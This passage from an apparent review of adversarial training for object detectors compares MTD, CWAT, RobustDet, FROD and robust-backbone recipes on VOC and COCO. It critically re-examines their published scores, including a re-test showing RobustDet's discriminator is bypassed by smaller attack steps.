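Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, and $y_k$ and $b_k$ are the true classes and boxes. $S_{\text{cls}}$ contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{\text{loc}}$ those that maximise the localisation loss. MTD searches only these two sets for the highest total loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training searches every image within the budget.

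In theory, this restriction cannot make the training attack stronger, since the worst image in the full range is at least as bad as the worst image in a part of it. Any benefit must arise because training solves the problem imperfectly. A single-step search can easily miss the worst image, and it may do better following one clear gradient than a sum of conflicting ones.

For each training image, the algorithm does the following:

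1. It adds random noise within the budget of 8.
2. From this starting point, it takes one FGSM step of size 8 that raises the classification loss, and clips the result to the budget.
3. From the same starting point, it takes one such step that raises the localisation loss, and clips again.
4. It computes the total loss on both images and keeps the image with the higher total.
5. It updates the detector's parameters to lower the total loss on that image.

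Suppose the losses for a photograph of a dog are as follows:

| Image | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| After the classification attack | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| After the localisation attack | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

Each attack raises both losses, but the classification attack produces the higher total, so the detector trains on the image from that attack. The update lowers the total loss of 6.4, including the 1.3 from localisation. Later in training, the detector may have learned to classify attacked dogs better. The totals might then be 3.3 for the classification attack and 3.5 for the localisation attack, and the algorithm would choose the image from the localisation attack.

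In practice, the classification attack (A_cls) may be the stronger of the two most of the time. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022), which introduced RobustDet, found that A_cls raised the classification loss much more than the localisation attack (A_loc) raised the localisation loss.

Two groups objected that MTD trains on only one kind of attack at a time. Chen and colleagues, who developed CWAT, pointed out that an image made from one loss may not attack both tasks effectively. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, made a similar point about YOLOv4, which has a separate objectness loss. In their t-SNE map of a street scene, the images from the classification and localisation attacks did not overlap, and those from an attack on objectness lay between them. They added the objectness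 attack as a third candidate and again trained on the image with the highest total loss. They report that this improved mAP under objectness attacks by up to 21 points on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and by up to 12 on COCO images of traffic.

The map only weakly supports the objection, because it shows a single photograph and t-SNE can distort the distances between groups. MTD also chooses an attack separately for every image and every update, so a detector can train on both attacks. The missing objectness attack is a more serious gap for detectors such as YOLO, because the TOG vanishing and fabrication attacks use the objectness loss.

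### MTD's results

Zhang and Wang trained SSD detectors with a VGG-16 backbone on the 07+12 images and tested them on VOC 2007, with a budget of 8. CLS uses only the classification attack in training, LOC only the localisation attack, and CON the total loss:

| Test images | Ordinary | CLS | LOC | CON | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| A_cls | 1.5 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 29.1 |
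| A_loc | 0.0 | 32.2 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.3 | 28.0 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| RAP | 6.6 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 44.9 |

All four kinds of adversarial training helped greatly under every attack, including DAG and RAP, which none of them used. MTD beat CON in every row, which supports the idea that the two losses interfere with each other. MTD's advantage over CLS was smaller. It scored 7.3 points higher under A_cls, but the two were within 1.5 points in every other row.

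LOC unexpectedly did better than CLS under A_cls, the attack CLS was trained on. Chen and colleagues list the same clean scores for the two variants but give 23.6 for CLS and 14.6 for LOC under a ten-step A_cls, which is the expected order. The ranking of the variants is therefore less certain than the large gap between all of them and ordinary training.

MTD trains with single gradient steps. Mądry and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on images from FGSM, another single-step method, had no resistance to PGD when the budget was large, so Zhang and Wang tested their detectors with different numbers of PGD steps. The ordinary detector's mAP fell towards zero within a few steps, while the mAP of CLS and LOC stayed fairly stable. MTD's random start may explain why CLS and LOC held up better than the FGSM-trained classifiers, since other researchers had found that it makes single-step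 training work better.

The gains also appeared with other networks. Under DAG, MTD raised SSD's score from 0.4 to 22.9 with a ResNet-50 backbone and from 0.5 to 26.2 with DarkNet53. It raised YOLOv3's score from 0.1 to 27.6. On images with perturbations transferred from other detectors, the MTD-trained SSD scored between 49.1 and 49.5, slightly above its 48.0 on clean images. The detector had trained only on perturbed images, which helps explain the difference.

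On COCO, Zhang and Wang tested only RAP, with 20 steps. After ordinary training, SSD with VGG-16 scored 39.8 on clean images and 2.8 under attack. After MTD, it scored 27.8 and 16.5. Five other combinations of detector and backbone scored between 18.0 and 24.7 on clean images after MTD and lost only 1.6 to 3.1 points under attack. These losses are probably small mainly because RAP is a weak attack. In the VOC tests, it was the weakest of the four attacks on every detector, and it lowered the MTD-trained SSD's score by only 3.1 points, compared with 18.9 for A_cls.

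### Balancing the classes

Chen and colleagues noticed another problem with the total loss. SSD averages it over all the default boxes that match an object, so a class with many matched boxes dominates the gradient. The attack then concentrates on that class and may leave the others nearly unharmed, so training on it does little to make the detector robust on those other classes. A single object with an extremely high loss can have the same effect.

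Their method, class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), computes the perturbation from a different average:

$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{b\,\in\,B_k}\left[\hat{l}_{\text{cls}}(b)+\hat{l}_{\text{loc}}(b)\right]$$

$K$ is the number of classes in the image, $B_k$ the set of matched boxes of class $k$, and $m_k$ the average loss on those boxes. If 18 boxes match people and 2 match a dog, the dog has 10% of the weight in the ordinary average and 50% in this one.

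The hats mark clipped losses, which cannot exceed 6. A classification loss of 6 means the detector gives the right class a probability of about 0.25%. Once the loss on a box passes 6, its gradient is zero and the attack works only on the remaining boxes, much as DAG drops proposals that the detector already gets wrong. CWAT uses the balanced loss only to compute the perturbation and still trains the detector on the ordinary detection loss.

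To save time, CWAT reuses each batch four times in a row (PBCAT later did so eight times). Chen and colleagues found CWAT 3.19 times faster than MTD, but they used their own version of MTD, which takes ten steps for each of the two attacks. The published algorithm takes one step for each, so most of the speed advantage might disappear against the original.

They tested SSD with ten-step attacks and a budget of 8. OWAT is a version of their method that clips the loss on each object but does not balance the classes. The last column shows an attack on the balanced loss:

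| Dataset | Training | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VOC | MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC | OWAT | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC | CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO | Ordinary | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO | MTD, fast version | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| COCO | OWAT | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
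| COCO | CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

Balancing the classes did not help on VOC, where OWAT scored slightly higher than CWAT in every column. On COCO, CWAT scored highest under all three attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that VOC images usually contain few classes, so there is little to balance. This is plausible, but CWAT's lead over MTD on COCO is only 1.2 to 2.1 points.

The comparison also depends on how well they rebuilt MTD, since no official code was available. Their version scored 22.1 under A_cls on VOC, 7 points below the published 29.1, and CWAT scored only 22.4. Under DAG, an undefended SSD scored 0.3 in the MTD paper but 29.1 in the CWAT paper, so CWAT's score of 50.3 under this attack does not show that it is a better defence than MTD, which scored 28.5.

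Chen and colleagues chose the clipping limit of 6 after trying several values on a simpler version of the method, and they report the results on the VOC 2007 test set. With a limit of 2, mAP was 53.5 on clean images and 19.1 under A_cls. The corresponding scores were 43.0 and 21.8 with a limit of 6, and 34.3 and 20.4 with a limit of 8. If they chose the limit using these test scores, CWAT's results on VOC are slightly optimistic.

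### Small objects and similar classes

Zhang and Wang show photographs in which their robust detector still fails. Many contain small objects, which ordinary detectors also find difficult. Others contain classes that look alike, which leads to detections with low confidence. Zhang and Wang give no scores for either group, and the COCO tables in the MTD, CWAT and RobustDet papers do not separate small objects from large ones.

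The CWAT paper reports AP for each VOC class under three attacks. The CWAT-trained detector scored 41.1 to 43.5 for cars but only 9.4 to 9.6 for potted plants, 10.0 to 10.2 for bottles and 10.7 to 10.9 for chairs. The low scores probably overstate how well it detected these classes. The undefended detector scored 9.1 or 9.2 on several classes, which suggests that the paper used VOC's old eleven-point rule. Under that rule, a single correct box can produce a score of 9.1, so the CWAT-trained detector may have missed nearly all plants and bottles.

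Plants and bottles are hard to detect even without an attack. The ordinary Fast R-CNN that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline scored 28.4 for plants and 37.6 for bottles. It scored much higher for cows (77.1), dogs (81.0) and cats (84.5), but under the class-wise attack CWAT scored only 3.3, 9.3 and 8.7 for these classes. These animals are often large in photographs, so size can't be the main reason for the low scores. A small perturbation may be enough to make a detector mistake one four-legged animal for another, which would fit the second kind of failure that Zhang and Wang observed, though CWAT scored higher for horses, at 28.4.

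The class scores also weaken the claim that CWAT protects all classes evenly. Under the class-wise attack, CWAT scored lower than OWAT on cows (3.3 against 5.8) and cats (8.7 against 10.0), two weak classes that balancing should help.

### The cost in clean accuracy

MTD lowered SSD's clean mAP on VOC by 24.1 points, a third of the original score, and CWAT lowered it by 23.9. On COCO, MTD lowered it by 12.0 points and CWAT by 21.4. Mądry and colleagues' robust classifier lost only about 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though accuracy and mAP are different scales.

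As a rough calculation, suppose a detector processes a mixture of clean images and images attacked with A_cls, and its overall score is the weighted average of its scores on the two. By Zhang and Wang's figures, the MTD detector scores so much lower on clean images that it beats the ordinary one only if more than 47% of the images are attacked. Few people would accept such a detector for everyday use, although the average is the wrong measure if an attacker can choose the one moment when a missed pedestrian matters.

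Zhang and Wang acknowledged the trade-off and left it to future work. The 2024 survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* still calls it a central theme of adversarial training for detectors.

Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the cause in the training recipe. MTD trains only on attacked images and uses the full budget in one step. They tried smaller budgets and mixed in clean images:

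$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\text{attacked image}) + \alpha\,L(\text{clean image})$$

With $\alpha = 0$ (no clean images), a smaller budget improved both clean and robust accuracy. Weighting clean and adversarial images equally raised clean accuracy further. They suspect that MTD's large single steps cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist one-step attacks but not others. But the scores of CLS and LOC stayed stable as the number of PGD steps grew, which is evidence against catastrophic overfitting, at least in its usual form.

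The next table shows their VOC results. Every training step has a size of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so more steps also mean a larger budget. The score under attack is the average AP50 for PGD with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps and a budget of 0.03. Feature alignment is an additional loss that keeps the backbone's features for an attacked image close to those for the clean one:

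| Detector | Training steps | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with alignment | Attacked, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 72.4 | 20.1 | 74.5 | 21.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 66.5 | 21.7 | 71.2 | 24.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 3 | 60.4 | 20.1 | 67.7 | 24.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 83.4 | 7.4 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 82.4 | 23.6 | 83.2 | 28.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3 | 82.2 | 13.7 | 82.5 | 26.0 |

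The trade-off was worst for YOLOv3, which, without alignment, lost 12 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness when training went from one step to three. Faster R-CNN lost only about one point on clean images, so the loss depends a lot on the detector. These scores are not directly comparable with MTD's because the average under attack includes a single-step attack, which is much easier to resist than a twenty-step one.

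On COCO, the milder training, which used alignment, preserved most of YOLOv3's clean accuracy but gave little protection. The detector scored 51.0 on clean images and 12.0 under attack, compared with 54.5 and 6.5 after ordinary training.

Two papers from 2021 claimed to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* used adversarial images as extra training data, with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images so that their different statistics would not mix. Combined with AutoAugment, which makes non-adversarial changes to training images, the method raised clean mAP on VOC 2012 by 0.3 to 1.3 points for six sizes of EfficientDet. AutoAugment may account for part of these gains.

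*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) extended feature alignment. An ordinary detector serves as the teacher, and a copy of it is trained on both clean and attacked images to match the features the teacher produces from the clean ones. On VOC, the copy's clean AP was 2.2 points higher than the teacher's. Compared with the best earlier adversarial training, its AP was 1.6 points higher on clean images but only 0.5 higher under attack. Neither this paper nor the earlier one on feature alignment shows that a detector can have high clean accuracy and also withstand strong attacks.

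### Separate weights for clean and attacked images

In 2022, Dong and colleagues suspected that one set of parameters can't handle clean and attacked images equally well, and tested this on an adversarially trained SSD. They trained it for a few more steps on a batch of either clean or attacked images, then measured how the loss changed on other images. Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images but raised it on most attacked images. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and the increase was larger.

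They also compared the parameter gradients from the two kinds of image, layer by layer:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2}$$

If $R$ is negative, a small update that lowers the loss on the attacked image raises it on the clean one. Dong and colleagues found negative values in the first few layers and large values elsewhere, and treated both as interference. Only the negative values are clear evidence of a conflict, because when $R$ is positive, an update for one image also helps the other. The experiment with extra training steps is more convincing evidence of a conflict than the values of $R$.

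Their detector, RobustDet, is an SSD whose convolutional layers have several alternative sets of weights (kernels). A small network, the discriminator, first examines the image and outputs a list of probabilities $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_M$. Each layer then uses a weighted average of its $M$ kernels:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose the layer has two kernels, and the same entry is 5 in the first and 1 in the second. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean photograph, the layer uses 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 for that entry. If it outputs 0.2 and 0.8 for an attacked version, the layer uses 1.8. The detector therefore processes the two images with different weights, each a blend of both kernels.

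The discriminator learns from groups of three images: an anchor $a$, another image $p$ of the same kind (clean or attacked), and an image $n$ of the opposite kind. Its loss is

$$\big[\mathrm{JS}(D_a, D_p) - \mathrm{JS}(D_a, D_n) + 0.6\big]_+$$

where $D$ is the list of probabilities for an image, JS measures how different two such lists are, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The loss disappears only when the image of the opposite kind is at least 0.6 further from the anchor than the image of the same kind. With natural logarithms, JS cannot exceed 0.69, so the discriminator has to give clean and attacked images almost completely different probabilities.

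An optional module adds a reconstruction task. From the features of an attacked image, it has to rebuild the *clean* image, which encourages the backbone to discard the perturbation. The detector was SSD with VGG-16, the budget was 8, and the published scores were:

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | Class-wise attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
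| VOC | RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| VOC | RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| COCO | Ordinary SSD | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| COCO | RobustDet | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| COCO | RobustDet with reconstruction | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

On VOC, RobustDet seemed almost to remove the trade-off. It lost only 2.1 points on clean images and scored far higher under A_cls than MTD or CWAT. Its typical confidence on clean images was also higher, at about 0.95 compared with 0.7 for MTD, which AP does not capture. On COCO, it lost 5.3 points on clean images, and reconstruction lowered every score. Dong and colleagues think that VGG-16 is too small to learn to reconstruct so many kinds of object.

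The RobustDet paper copied the scores for MTD and CWAT from the earlier papers and subtracted them from its own baseline of 77.5, so its comparison with these methods is not entirely fair. This gives MTD a loss of 29.5 points on clean images, but its loss from its own baseline of 72.1 was 24.1. The VOC row for MTD also combines two detectors, since the score under the class-wise attack comes from the CWAT team's re-implementation. These discrepancies are small compared with RobustDet's apparent lead.

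A bigger concern is how much the detector depends on the discriminator. An attacker who can alter the image can also try to alter the discriminator's output, so that the layers use the weights meant for clean images. Dong and colleagues designed the discriminator's loss to reduce this danger. Without that loss, the score under A_cls fell from 41.5 to 37.3. But the loss trains the discriminator to recognise only the kinds of perturbation used in training, so it is unclear how well the defence works when an attacker reaches the same budget in smaller steps.

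## Repeating the tests with stronger attacks

RobustDet's high scores came from tests with attacks in which every step was as large as the whole budget. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2025, Li and colleagues used the published RobustDet model and code and changed only the step size. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, RobustDet's AP50 on VOC under the classification attack was 0.7, compared with 41.5 in the original paper.

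The repeated tests used the same attack on every detector: twenty PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, with gradients computed through the whole defended model. Steps of a quarter of the budget were more effective than steps of a tenth, a half or all of it. The tests left out AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing robust classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks suit only classification.

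### Why smaller steps search better

Large steps can jump over a harmful change that lies well inside the budget. Take a single pixel, let $\delta$ be its change from the original value, and suppose the detector's loss depends on it like this:

$$L(\delta) = 30 - (\delta - 3)^2, \qquad -8 \le \delta \le 8$$

The most harmful change to the pixel is +3. PGD uses only the sign of the slope at the current point. At $\delta = 0$ the loss is 21 and the slope is positive, so a step of 8 takes the pixel to +8, where the loss is only 5. The slope there is negative, so the next step takes the pixel back to 0. After twenty steps the pixel is at 0 again and the loss is still 21. With steps of 2, the pixel moves to 2 and then alternates between 4 and 2, where the loss is 29.

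If the loss had kept rising to the edge of the budget, both attacks would have ended at +8. Step size therefore makes little difference on a detector whose loss keeps rising. This may be why large steps were enough to break undefended detectors.

A real image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The gradient estimates the effect of changing each one slightly, and that estimate may be wrong if they all change by 8 levels at once. Very small steps, however, may not move a value far enough. Twenty steps of a tenth of the budget cover 16 levels, which is just enough to cross the permitted range if the slope never changes sign.

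RobustDet also had a weakness in its discriminator, the small network that distinguishes clean images from attacked ones and sets the detector's weights accordingly. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates easily bypassed it. Both kinds of attack limit the final perturbation to 8 levels, but an image changed by 8 levels in one step probably already resembles the attacked images from training, so the detector switches to its robust weights. An image changed by 2 levels probably still resembles a clean one, and later steps can follow the gradient through the discriminator to keep it classified as clean.

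### MTD and CWAT against plain adversarial training

The re-test also covered MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training, which simply attacks the total detection loss. Li and colleagues trained these on SSD and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and larger images. The last three rows use a different starting backbone. All scores are AP50 on VOC 2007 with a budget of 8:

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, A_cls | SSD, A_loc | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, A_cls | Faster R-CNN, A_loc |
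|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Plain, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| MTD, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
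| CWAT, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

RobustDet scored below the undefended SSD under both attacks. MTD and CWAT protected the detector, but no better than plain adversarial training. Even under the class-wise attack it trains on, CWAT had no real advantage over plain adversarial training, scoring 20.4 against 20.3 on SSD and 20.8 against 21.8 on Faster R-CNN.

For MTD, this differs sharply from the original experiments, where it beat training on the total loss by 10.8 points under A_cls. However, Li and colleagues built their own version of MTD. They describe it as attacking, for each object, whichever of its two losses is larger, while the published algorithm makes one image per loss and trains on the worse image. Their result may therefore reflect their version more than Zhang and Wang's method. The RobustDet result doesn't have this problem, because it comes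 from the released model and anyone can repeat it.

The table gives one score per detector and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of about a point mean little. The gap between adversarially trained detectors with and without a robust backbone is much larger. On Faster R-CNN, a robust backbone added 12.6 to 13.2 points under A_cls, while the choice among the three training methods changed the score by at most 1.4.

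### Starting from a robust backbone

MTD, CWAT and RobustDet all started from backbones trained on clean images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They introduced attacks only during detection training. VOC is small for adversarial training, which needs a lot of data.

Li and colleagues moved part of the adversarial training to the larger dataset. Their recipe has two stages:

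1. Start from a backbone that someone has adversarially trained to classify ImageNet. They used a publicly available ResNet-50.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked detection images, but update the backbone with a tenth of the usual learning rate, so that it changes slowly and keeps its robustness.

The second stage reuses each batch four times, like CWAT, so it takes about as much total computation as ordinary training. The perturbation moves by the full budget each time, the same step size that made earlier tests too easy. This step size hardly affected the results of training. A Faster R-CNN trained with ten PGD steps of size 2 scored 32.4 under A_cls, compared with 32.2 for the faster method, although the ten-step method needs eleven pairs of passes through the network for each update.

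An ablation, which changes one part of the recipe at a time, shows where the gain comes from. SGD and AdamW are two common rules for updating a network's parameters:

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary VOC detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| From an ordinary VOC detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
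| Robust | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Replacing only the backbone raised A_cls by 10 points with SGD, about three-quarters of the total gain. With AdamW at the full learning rate, almost all the benefit disappeared, apparently because the backbone changed so much that its earlier training no longer helped. A frozen backbone did nearly as well under attack as a slowly changing one but scored 5 points lower on clean images.

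The recipe also eases the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Reusing each batch only twice gave 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under A_cls. That detector lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training and was still more robust than any re-tested detector with an ordinary backbone. Six repetitions gave 64.7 and 31.1, both lower than with four.

Adversarially training the robust backbone on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, though developers can download one that is already trained. Extra training time alone does not explain the gains, because detectors with ordinary backbones stopped improving well below the recipe's score even after ten times as much adversarial training. Doubling the recipe's own training schedule raised the clean score by 0.4 and lowered A_cls by 1.0, which the paper calls modest gains.

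### Three detectors on COCO

Li and colleagues then tried the recipe on COCO 2017 with three detectors of very different design, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR. They halved the budget to 4, so these scores aren't comparable with the VOC ones. ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the size of ResNet-50. All scores are AP50, and every adversarial row uses plain adversarial training:

| Detector | Training and backbone | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | Class-wise attack |
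|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| FCOS | adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
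| FCOS | adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| FCOS | adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| DN-DETR | adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| DN-DETR | adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

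The robust ResNet-50 raised every score, although DN-DETR gained only 0.2 points under A_loc. Under A_cls, the three designs score within 2.5 points of one another with this backbone. Replacing it with ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts that turn its features into boxes. This conclusion fits the A_cls results best. Under the class-wise attack, Faster R-CNN leads FCOS by more than 5 points with either robust backbone, so the rest of the detector also has some effect.

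ConvNeXt-T differs from ResNet-50 in both architecture and robustness. As an ImageNet classifier, it keeps 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. To separate the two factors, the team also built detectors on a second ConvNeXt-T, whose adversarial training had been less effective (44.4% under AutoAttack). These detectors scored 2.2 to 3.1 points lower under A_cls than those built on the first ConvNeXt-T, so better adversarial training of the classifier makes the detector more robust too.

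A test on a plain classifier suggests why the early layers matter. The team split a ResNet-50 into a shallow and a deep half with about the same number of parameters, and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Accuracy under PGD was 38.6% when the shallow half was trained and 9.9% when the deep half was trained. Perturbations tend to grow from layer to layer, so they may be too large to suppress by the time they reach the deep half.

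They also used this idea to redesign the three detectors, with more layers in the backbone and smaller detection heads. A_cls scores rose slightly for all three, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, with no loss of speed.

### Small objects

With the robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors scored only 5.3 to 6.4 AP on small COCO objects under A_cls, compared with 22.2 to 26.7 on large ones. The ConvNeXt-T backbone raised the small-object scores to between 7.1 and 8.6.

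Li and colleagues attribute the low scores on small objects under attack to low clean accuracy, since small objects are hard to detect even without an attack. This is only part of the reason, because attacks also reduce scores on small objects by a larger proportion. Faster R-CNN fell from 15.0 to 5.6 on small objects, keeping 37% of its clean score, and from 40.7 to 22.2 on large ones, keeping 55%. FCOS kept 39% and DN-DETR 42% on small objects, while both kept about 54% on large ones. A robust detector is therefore likely to do worst on small objects such as distant pedestrians.

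Under A_cls, all three detectors failed most often by missing objects and drawing boxes around background. Zhang and Wang had noticed confusion between similar classes in their failure cases, but it was not among the main effects here.

### Transfer between detectors with the same backbone

The team also tested transfer attacks using the three designs and two robust backbones. Perturbations did more damage when the source and target shared a backbone than when they shared a detection design. A Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 32.4 when the attacker had full access to it, 36.3 under perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone, and 41.0 under perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50.

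The gap isn't always that wide. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 scored about 34 under perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors and 35.3 to 35.9 under those from ConvNeXt-T detectors. Detectors with the same backbone all started from the same downloaded weights, so the experiment can't show whether perturbations transfer because of the shared architecture or the shared starting weights.

The effect is stronger in undefended detectors. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six detectors trained on the driving dataset BDD100k, with a budget of 16. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the mAP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, from 28.7 to 2.2. They cut the mAP of another Faster R-CNN, with a transformer backbone, only from 31.8 to 17.0.

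This agrees with the DAG experiments of 2017 but less well with the TOG experiments, in which a shared VGG-16 backbone did not always help the attacker. Using a popular public backbone is therefore a risk for a defender, because an attacker can download the same robust ResNet-50, build a detector on it and use that detector to compute perturbations. In these tests, however, such perturbations did much less damage than attacks computed on the target itself.

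### Does a robust backbone help by itself?

Awais, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *FROD*, seem at first to contradict these results. They replaced the ResNet-50 backbone of a RetinaNet with an adversarially trained one, then trained the detector on VOC as usual. Clean mAP fell from 64.8 to 59.6. Under a ten-step classification attack with a budget of 8, mAP was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary detector. They conclude that a robust backbone does not by itself make a detector robust.

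The two studies differ in how they trained the detector after swapping in the robust backbone. Awais and colleagues trained on clean images and updated three of the backbone's four blocks, which erased its robustness. Li and colleagues trained on attacked images and kept the backbone from changing much. In Li and colleagues' ablation, a milder version of the same failure occurred with AdamW at the full learning rate, where even training on attacked images did not preserve the benefit. The two studies agree that a robust backbone is useful and that detection training can destroy its robustness.

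They also arrived at similar remedies. Awais and colleagues found that the detector kept more robustness when they retrained fewer blocks, so they retrained at most one. They also let the backbone's batch normalisation layers, which detection code usually freezes, adapt to the new images. These layers rescale features using averages collected during training. Updating them raised mAP under attack from 10.2 to 20.3.

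These two changes make up the basic method, FROD, which never trains the detector on attacked images and costs no more than ordinary training. An extended version, FROD-DAT, adds a penalty when the backbone's features drift away from those of a frozen robust copy. It also switches to single-step adversarial training for the last 20 of 50 epochs (passes through the training images), which nearly doubles the total training time. The VOC scores were:

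| Detector | Method | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | FROD | 67.1 | 20.2 |
| RetinaNet | FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | FROD | 69.6 | 16.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | FROD-DAT | 66.9 | 25.0 |

FROD therefore shows that part of a classifier's robustness can survive detection training on clean images alone, which the other study did not test. Adversarial training still produces more robustness. The Faster R-CNN trained with Li and colleagues' recipe scored 32.2 under A_cls at the same budget, against an attack with twice as many steps, and its clean score was about the same as FROD's. The two teams' training settings also differ in other ways, so the exact size of the gap means little.

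FROD's comparison with earlier defences is weaker than it looks. Its rows for MTD and CWAT on VOC match the scores that the CWAT paper gives for SSD, a different detector with a different backbone. The text says FROD outperforms CWAT under A_cls, but the table lists FROD at 20.2 and CWAT at 22.4. Only FROD-DAT beats CWAT, by 2.8 points. The attacks are white-box, but the paper does not state their step size.

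### Limiting how much a perturbation can grow

Most defences in this field show the detector attacked images. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead restrict the network itself. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if a change to its input can never change its output by more than $L$ times as much:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it 1,024 times. If every layer has a constant of 1, the change cannot grow.

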